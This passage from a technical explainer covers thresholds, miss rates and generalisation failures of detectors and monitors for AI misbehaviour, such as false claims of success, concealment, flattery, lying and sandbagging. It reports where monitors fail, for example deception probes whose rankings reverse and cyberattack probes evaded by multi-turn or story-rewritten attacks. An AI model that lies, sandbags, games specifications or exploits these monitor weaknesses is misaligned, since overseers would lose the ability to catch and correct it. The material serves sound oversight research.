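If a probe is calibrated for an even mix of positives and negatives but the mix in use is different, the team can convert the threshold. It multiplies the odds of 1/50 by the ratio of negatives to positives in use, then converts the result back into a score. For false claims, with 24 negatives per positive, the odds become 0.48 and the threshold 0.32. For flattery, with 199 negatives per positive, the threshold is 0.80. The relative harm of a missed case and a false alarm is the same for both labels, but flattery needs a much higher score because it is rarer.

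If the team doesn't know how the scores relate to probabilities, it can try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Flores and colleagues cite a proof that choosing the best threshold this way is equivalent to recalibrating the model and applying the formula.

Net benefit is a way to check whether a detector is worth using. If a false alarm counts 1/50 as much as a miss, the detector from the first worked example, with 320 hits and 960 false alarms, has a net benefit of 320 − 960/50, or about 301. Flagging all 10,000 transcripts gives 400 − 9,600/50, or 208, and flagging nothing gives 0. If a miss were less than three times as bad as a false alarm, the detector's net benefit would be negative, and the team would do better to switch it off.

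### Setting a limit on false alarms

Some teams cannot quantify the harm of a missed case but know what false positive rate they can tolerate. They sort the negatives by score and place the threshold so that only the permitted share lies at or above it. With 9,600 negatives and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the 96th-highest negative score.

*PSA*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, asks anyone who presents a detector of misaligned AI to report the TPR at FPRs of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. It also asks for a ROC curve with both axes logarithmic, which makes the low rates visible.

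The idea of reporting TPR at a low FPR comes from research on privacy attacks. An attack that reliably extracts a secret about one person in 1,000, and guesses for everyone else, is serious even though its AUROC is only about 0.5005. At an FPR of 0.001%, its TPR would be about 0.1%, or 100 times what guessing achieves. At an FPR of 5%, its TPR would be almost the same as that of guessing. The reported FPR should therefore be lower when the important cases are rarer.

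Reporting results at the same three false-alarm rates also makes detectors from different papers easier to compare, as long as the papers use similar negatives. But Zhang and colleagues' test has only 295 negatives, so one false alarm is a rate of 0.34%, and the test is too small to measure performance at 0.1%.

### Setting a review budget

Reviewers often have a fixed amount of time. If they have 40 hours and each transcript takes five minutes, they can read 480, so the threshold is the 480th-highest score. Flores and colleagues show that when the number of flagged items is fixed, precision, recall and net benefit all rank detectors in the same order, because all three then depend only on how many of those items are true positives.

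A fixed reading budget limits the workload but not the number of misses. Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves, its AUROC is 0.95, and there are 400 false claims among 10,000 transcripts. Reading the 480 highest-scoring transcripts would find about 253 false claims and miss 147. If the number of false claims doubled to 800, reading 480 transcripts would find about 394 and miss 406. The threshold would have to rise to keep the workload at 480, even though the assistant had become less honest.

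Raising a threshold to fit a budget also works badly if genuine cases do not score higher than false ones. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from safety monitors for AI agents. Across four combinations of dataset and monitor, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms concerned safe runs. True and false alarms were mixed in the monitors' score order, so a stricter threshold would have removed many of both.

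The proposed remedy is a second model that reorders the alarms. It learns from a small set of runs that raised no alarm and that people had verified as safe, so nobody has to label alarms. When reviewers read only 5% of the alarms, it found 33.3% more false alarms than the best competing method. But 5% of 510 alarms is about 26, so the gain is at most about seven alarms.

Yan and colleagues also put the likely false alarms first. This order suits a team that wants to clear them quickly, but a team looking for misbehaviour would have to start from the other end.

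Teams often face several of these limits at once. *Partial VOROS* (2025) proposes a metric for ranking classifiers that accounts for error costs, a required precision and a cap on the number of alerts. The paper tests the metric on hospital alerts for patients at risk of dying, where staff can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

### Setting a target miss rate

If missing cases is the main worry, the team can set the threshold at one of the lowest scores among known positives that it did not use in training. With 50 such positives and the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, the expected false negative rate (FNR) is 5/51, or 9.8%.

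Suppose a detector's threshold is the fifth-lowest score among 50 held-out positives. A new positive from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, and the detector misses it if it lands in one of the lowest five, so the expected false negative rate (FNR) is 5/51. In general, a threshold at the k-th lowest score among n positives gives an expected FNR of k/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the score distribution, as long as ties are rare. This formula does not hold if the positives in use differ from the held-out ones.

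The 9.8% is an average over many possible sets of 50 positives, and a team has only one set. The true FNR at its threshold has a 5% chance of being above 17% and a 5% chance of being below 4%. A team that wants to be 95% sure of missing fewer than 10% of positives should use the second-lowest score as its threshold instead.

The team cannot get an unbiased miss rate from the same 50 positives it used to choose the threshold. Four of them fall below the threshold, which gives an apparent miss rate of 8%. The team needs to estimate the rate on other positives.

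For the bell-curve detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and 400 false claims among 10,000 transcripts, the four rules have roughly these results:

| Rule | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 50 false alarms | 372 | 28 | 1,904 | 190 hours |
| FPR of at most 1% | 200 | 200 | 96 | 25 hours |
| 480 transcripts to read | 253 | 147 | 227 | 40 hours |
| Expected FNR of 9.8% | 361 | 39 | 1,447 | 151 hours |

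A team can check one threshold rule against another. Moving from the 480-transcript budget to the cost-based threshold catches 119 more false claims and adds 1,677 false alarms, about 14 per extra catch. If the team really considers one miss as bad as 50 false alarms, its budget is too small.

### False alarms from several detectors

The error rates so far concern one detector, but a team with overlapping labels runs one per label on every item. Suppose it has 14 detectors, each with an FPR of 1%, and their false alarms are independent. The share of clean items that at least one of them flags is

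1 − 0.99¹⁴ = 13%

If the detectors tend to make the same mistakes, the share of clean items that get at least one flag is lower, and could be as low as 1%. If no two detectors ever flag the same clean item, it is 14%. The easiest way to measure this share is to run all the detectors on a set of clean items and count how many get flagged.

If the detectors are independent, each one needs an FPR of about 0.07% to hold the combined rate to 1%. For a bell-curve detector with an AUROC of 0.95, this lowers the TPR from 50% to about 19%. The team can also divide the false-positive allowance unequally, by giving more of it to the labels where a miss does the most harm or by dropping a detector that finds almost nothing.

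### How many positives a miss rate needs

A test with no misses can sound more reassuring than it is. If a detector's true FNR were 5.8%, it would still catch all of 50 random positives 5% of the time. Zero misses in 50 therefore leaves an upper limit of about 6% at 95% confidence. With n positives and no misses, the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The AgentDecept probe caught all 37 falsifications at its loosest threshold, which puts the one-sided 95% upper limit on its miss rate at 7.8%. At the strictest threshold it caught 7 of 37, and the 95% interval for its true positive rate runs from about 8% to 35%.

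To show that an FNR is below 1%, a team needs about 300 positives and no misses. If flattery occurs in 0.5% of transcripts, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 random transcripts to find that many, which would take 5,000 hours at five minutes each. Few teams will do this. Some will write artificial examples or search for likely cases, but their miss rate will describe those examples, which may be easier or harder than real ones. Others will have to accept a wide confidence interval for the FNR.

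### Monitors that only answer yes or no

Language models that act as monitors often return only a verdict, so they have no threshold to adjust. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests 22 such monitors on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same task. It reports the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately.

Monitors with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54), as we would expect if they differed partly in how readily they flag a case. The prompt also changes the balance between misses and false alarms. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts on four older monitors. One asked for only a verdict, one also asked for quoted evidence, and one added a few labelled examples. Each cell gives the miss rate, the false alarm rate and Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates.

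| Monitor | Verdict only | With evidence | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36%, 32%, J = 0.32 | 25%, 50%, J = 0.25 | 18%, 48%, J = 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17%, 41%, J = 0.42 | 13%, 53%, J = 0.34 | 22%, 35%, J = 0.43 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15%, 36%, J = 0.49 | 7%, 58%, J = 0.35 | 11%, 46%, J = 0.43 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30%, 39%, J = 0.31 | 20%, 36%, J = 0.44 | 30%, 29%, J = 0.41 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mainly moves the operating point. GPT-4o-mini's results fit this well, since the examples halved its misses, raised its false alarms by half and left J almost the same. But asking Qwen3-14B for evidence reduced both kinds of error, which does not fit their conclusion.

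Asking Gemini-2.5-Flash for evidence lowered its miss rate by 8 percentage points and raised its false alarm rate by 22. Half of the benchmark's items are misbehaviour, so each extra catch comes with far fewer extra false alarms there than it would where misbehaviour is rare. If 1% of 10,000 responses were misbehaviour, the evidence prompt would catch 8 more cases and raise about 2,180 more false alarms, or about 272 for each extra catch.

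A miss rate alone can also mislead about what training did to a monitor. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their full training set and tested it on specification gaming in code, where a model exploits loopholes in how others will judge its work. The miss rate rose from 43% to 78%, which they count as a failure to generalise. But the false alarm rate fell from 47% to under 1%, and J rose from 0.10 to 0.21. The monitor flagged far fewer responses after training, and may have become slightly better at telling responses with specification gaming from those without it. With raw scores, they could have compared the two versions at the same false alarm rate.

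*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guard models on 79,331 texts, 54.7% of them unsafe, and ranked them by recall, arguing that missing harmful content is worse than flagging safe content. Qwen Guard had the highest recall, at 84.0%. Llama Guard caught 33.3% of the unsafe texts and GPT-OSS Safeguard caught 24.9%, although both models are several times larger than Qwen Guard.

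Recall alone is a poor basis for ranking models, because a model that flags every text would get 100%. It would also have an F1 of 0.71, higher than 8 of the 14 models. Qwen Guard's precision of 68.8% implies that it flagged about 46% of the safe texts.

Qwen Guard's first place also depends on how its "controversial" label is counted. The model labels each text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe lowers recall to 46.8%, which would put the model in tenth place, and raises precision to 89.1%, which implies an FPR of about 7%. J is 0.38 with the first choice and 0.40 with the second, so the model separates safe from unsafe texts about equally well either way. The better choice depends on how serious it is to miss an unsafe text.

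The 46% probably overstates how often Qwen Guard would flag ordinary messages. All the safe texts came from one dataset, where an automatic toxicity score of up to 0.5 counted as safe. Lowering that limit to 0.3 would leave only 7,479 of the 35,938 safe texts, so nearly four in five had scores between 0.3 and 0.5. Many of the false alarms may therefore be borderline texts that some moderators would want to see.

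The results for single categories are more useful to someone choosing a guard model than the overall ranking. These are the shares of unsafe texts that four of the models missed:

| Model | Violence | Profanity | Threats | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 1.9% | 23.8% | 27.4% | 15.9% |
| MD-Judge | 1.1% | 56.9% | 32.4% | 29.1% |
| EthicalEye | 81.4% | 7.7% | 55.8% | 39.7% |
| Llama Guard | 19.3% | 87.9% | 79.5% | 66.7% |

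EthicalEye would work well for filtering swear words but very badly for finding violent content. The overall miss rate depends on the mix of categories in the test. Harassment and threats make up more than half of the texts, while suicide and self-harm account for only 173, so a model could miss every text about suicide and raise its overall miss rate by less than half a percentage point.

### Reporting misses by label

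A report on missed cases should give the number of positives and misses for each label, the FPR at the chosen threshold, and the FPR's unit. For the invented collection, suppose the three detectors' scores follow bell curves with the AUROCs given earlier, and the team allows each detector an FPR of 1% per transcript.

| Label | AUROC | Positives | Missed | FNR (95% interval) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
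| False claim of success | 0.98 | 400 | 113 | 28% (24% to 33%) | 96 |
| Concealment | 0.96 | 200 | 88 | 44% (37% to 51%) | 98 |
| Flattery | 0.61 | 50 | 49 | 98% (89% to 100%) | 100 |

The AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.96 are close, but the concealment detector misses 44% of its cases and the false-claim detector misses 28%. If the three detectors' false alarms are independent, about 281 (3%) of the 9,450 transcripts with no label will get at least one flag. The flattery detector finds one case for every 100 false alarms, so it is worth using only if the team considers missing a case of flattery at least 100 times as bad as reading a harmless transcript.

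## Checking that the result holds in use

The three detectors would keep their error rates in use only if new transcripts resembled the test set. If they don't, the scores can all move up or down, which changes the error rates at a fixed threshold but leaves the order of the scores and the AUROC unchanged. Moving the threshold corrects this. The order can also get worse, often because the detector learned a cue peculiar to the test set, and fixing that requires a better detector.

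### When the scores shift

The earlier false-claim detector has bell-curve scores, an AUROC of 0.95 and a threshold that gives an FPR of 1%. Suppose an update changes the assistant's writing style, which moves every transcript's score by half a standard deviation.

| | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Hits | False alarms | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.95 | 50% | 1.0% | 200 | 96 | 25 hours |
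| All scores lower | 0.95 | 31% | 0.2% | 123 | 23 | 12 hours |
| All scores higher | 0.95 | 69% | 3.4% | 277 | 326 | 50 hours |

A drop in the scores could easily be mistaken for an improvement, because it halves the amount reviewers have to read. Lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation would restore the original results.

The scores don't all have to move by the same amount, as long as they stay in order. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, propose reporting a drift score alongside AUROC. With V for the validation data and T for the test data,

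drift = ∫ [(TPR_V(t) − TPR_T(t))² + (TNR_V(t) − TNR_T(t))²] dt

where t runs over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This picks up shifts that AUROC misses, but it also counts thresholds that nobody would use. A team that has already chosen a threshold learns more by comparing the error rates there.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models (language models not yet trained to chat). He then applied the probes unchanged to versions that DeepSeek had trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. On prompts from OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse too much, AUROC changed by at most 0.042. But the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the DeepSeek versions. They probably caught more of the harmful prompts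 too, since the ranking had hardly changed.

Google's system for reading mammograms had a similar problem. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set its threshold on scans from around 2016, then ran it at 12 London screening sites in late 2023 and early 2024 without letting it affect anyone's care. Its AUROC per breast was 0.98 on both the old and the new scans. But it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

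The researchers had aimed to stay within two percentage points of the human rate, so they raised the threshold after about two weeks. The system then flagged 6.7% of women at the first service, which was right at the limit, and 10.0% at the second, which was well above it. Human readers flagged 4.7% at both. Newer machines may explain part of the shift. In the older data, the system flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one.

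A single threshold can also work on one part of the data and fail on another. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median score was 10 for images from a Siemens machine and 3 for those from a Philips machine. With one threshold for all machines, the system caught 90.5% of the cancers on the Siemens images but only 23 of 35 (66%) on the Philips images. A lower threshold for Philips raised this to 27 of 35 (77%). This result is probably optimistic, because Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they tested. They suspect that the training data contained too few Philips images, a problem that changing the threshold can't fix.

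### When the ranking fails

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector trained on some kinds of lies can find others. They built 12 settings that push language models to lie, for instance by having a model protect a company's reputation. To check that a false answer was a lie and not a mistake, they also asked the model the same question neutrally. They then trained Gemma-3 models on half of the lie types to judge whether they themselves had lied, and tested them on the other half.

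On the familiar types, training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95. On the new types, AUROC reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without training. If the scores followed bell curves, a drop in AUROC from 0.95 to 0.725 would lower the TPR at a 1% FPR from 50% to about 7%.

The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looked like. Training on cases where a model pretended it couldn't draw pictures with text characters helped with cases where a model deliberately played chess badly, which also involves pretending to be unable to do something. Training on factual lies did not help with lies told in a role. Label errors may also have lowered the results, since about a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the detectors did very well on familiar types whose labels came from the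 same process.

Tsatsos's probes also ranked prompts less well on new data. He trained them on XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?". The table compares the probes with a classifier that uses only the characters of the prompt. The last column gives the share of OR-Bench's 1,319 harmless but alarming prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold.

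| Detector | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | |

The Llama probe lost nearly all its advantage over the text-only classifier. The scores also shifted, and a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. Part of this drop may come from overfitting, if Tsatsos set the threshold on the same 450 prompts he used to train the probes. A probe with thousands of weights can separate its own training prompts almost perfectly, which would make the threshold too strict for any new prompt.

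A probe's ranking can reverse on a new dataset. In one experiment, researchers trained linear probes for deception on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three datasets from the safety lab Apollo Research. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the mean AUROC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play dialogues did worst on sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273, which means they usually scored honest answers above deceptive ones.

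Reversing the sign of those scores would give AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but a team would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know to reverse it. The role-play data is free conversation and the sandbagging data is multiple-choice answers. That difference alone can't reverse a ranking, since honest and deceptive sandbagging answers have the same format. Some cue must accompany deception in one dataset and honesty in the other. For example, a probe that measured length would produce this result if deceptive replies were longer than honest ones in role-play but shorter in sandbagging.

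When labels overlap, one label can serve as a cue for another. Half of the 200 concealment transcripts in the invented collection also contain a false claim. A "concealment" detector that only recognised false claims would have an AUROC of 0.73. If the two behaviours stopped occurring together, its AUROC would fall to 0.48.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in four models that read chest X-rays. When they used an image generator to add one finding to X-rays that showed none, the models' scores for other findings changed too. Adding a lung mass raised the scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles, even in the model that relied least on such cues. Some of these changes may have been correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart without being prompted to. Training a model on both edited and real images raised its AUROC for five of six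 findings on X-rays from an outside hospital collection.

A detector can keep a high AUROC on new data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise situations where a model's answer could have serious consequences. The best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on four datasets from other sources, including medical notes and transcripts of software use. The researchers had removed training examples whose label could be guessed from a single word, which may have helped. They had also dropped ambiguous cases from the test data, so real traffic would be harder. Even on this easier data, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate.

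### From short to long inputs

Input length can change greatly between testing and use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code.

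| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (weighted mean) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 parts | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging the scores of all tokens can hide an attack in a long prompt. Suppose an attack takes up 900 tokens that score +5 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the mean is 4.4. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.994, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. Using the highest token score avoids this, but a single odd token can then trigger a false alarm, and a long prompt is more likely to contain one. Kramár and colleagues chose the probe in the last row, which averages over short windows and uses the highest average. Training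 the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

The researchers report each dataset's error rates at preset thresholds, not AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether the scores shifted or the ranking failed. The probe that flagged 82.1% of ordinary long prompts might have worked well with a higher threshold for long prompts. They chose the thresholds on validation data that contained no long prompts. AUROC on the long prompts alone would have shown whether a separate threshold could help.

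### Harmful requests and harmful answers

A detector can rank items well for a target other than the one its users need to predict. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, compared two uses of the same kind of probe on four families of open models. The mean AUROC was 0.98 for detecting harmful requests but 0.83 for predicting whether the model's answer would be unsafe. These targets differ because a model can recognise a harmful request and refuse it.

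Easy negatives can hide a detector's failure on harder cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and the model complies with 10 of those and refuses 90. A detector that only separates harmful requests from harmless ones has an AUROC of 0.955 for detecting unsafe answers across all requests, but 0.5 among the harmful requests alone.

In a later experiment, Li and colleagues trained new probes directly on labels for the answers. On Llama, the AUROC was 0.983 overall and 0.973 among harmful requests, so the activations predicted the label before the model wrote the answer. On the other three model families, the overall AUROC ranged from 0.889 to 0.938. Language models assigned the labels, and the researchers have not yet tested these probes on answers to requests from another source.

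### Checks before use

A team can catch many of these problems before deploying a detector. The most useful check is to hold out whole sources or label types, because a random split can put near-copies of the same item in both the training and test sets. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, the same requests appeared in both sets. Their later experiment kept all copies of a request in one set. For the invented collection, a team could train the false-claim detector on coding tasks and test it on email tasks.

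The team should also train a simple classifier on the text alone and test it on the same items. If this does about as well as the probe, the test gives no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond wording. Response length is an even simpler baseline, and in one of Li and colleagues' tests on Llama, it alone gave an AUROC of 0.995.

Positive and negative examples should have the same format, including length, layout and numbering. Li and colleagues found that the item numbers in their first experiment correlated with the labels, so a probe could have scored well by using the numbers. They fixed the numbering before training the new probes.

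If the test data comes from several sources, the evaluator should compute AUROC for each source before pooling the data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUROC was 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from the National Institutes of Health. On X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, it was 0.815.

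The pooled figure was so high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. About 91% of all pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule that predicted pneumonia for every Mount Sinai X-ray and none of the NIH ones would therefore have an AUROC of about (0.91 + 0.80) / 2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule. They also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems, so a pneumonia model could easily have learned to tell the hospitals apart too.

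Deep-learning models for radiology often perform worse on external data. *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* cites a systematic review in which 81% of the studies found such a drop.

The last check is to measure the FPR again on recent ordinary traffic, without yet acting on the alerts. When positives are rare, this needs few labels, because nearly all alerts are false alarms and the share of transcripts flagged is close to the FPR. If a detector flags 2% of recent transcripts and at most 0.5% of all recent transcripts are positive, its FPR must be between 1.5% and 2.0%. The team can then reset the threshold and repeat the measurement after each update to the assistant. It should also read some of the flagged transcripts, because a rise in alerts can mean that the behaviour has become more common. If the ranking is poor, adding a few labelled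 examples from real use to the training data may help, as McKenzie and colleagues' probes improved with as few as 32.

### Misses among very rare cases

Ordinary traffic reveals false alarms but provides almost no information about misses. In the earlier example, a detector caught 50 of the 100 positives among a million transcripts at a 1% FPR. If the scores of the positives alone fell by half a standard deviation, it would catch only 31. The number of alerts would fall from about 10,049 to 10,030, a change far too small to notice.

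Reading transcripts that the detector did not flag is hardly more practical. The 50 missed cases are spread among about 990,000 transcripts, so even a random sample of 10,000 would have a 60% chance of containing none of them. Reading only the transcripts that scored just below the threshold would find more, but it would miss the cases that scored near the bottom.

A second detector of a different kind can give a rough estimate of the first detector's TPR. If reviewers confirm 40 of the second detector's alerts as real cases, and the first detector had flagged 30 of those, the estimate is 75%. That is probably too high, because cases that one detector finds tend to be easier for the other to find.

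Many cancers missed in breast screening are eventually found, and Kelly and colleagues used 39 months of follow-up to count them in the older data. They had no such follow-up during the trial at the London sites, so they monitored the share of women flagged instead. A false claim missed in a transcript, however, may never be found.

That leaves artificial or deliberately provoked cases, and miss rates can vary widely among them. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), 26.3% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, and 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story.
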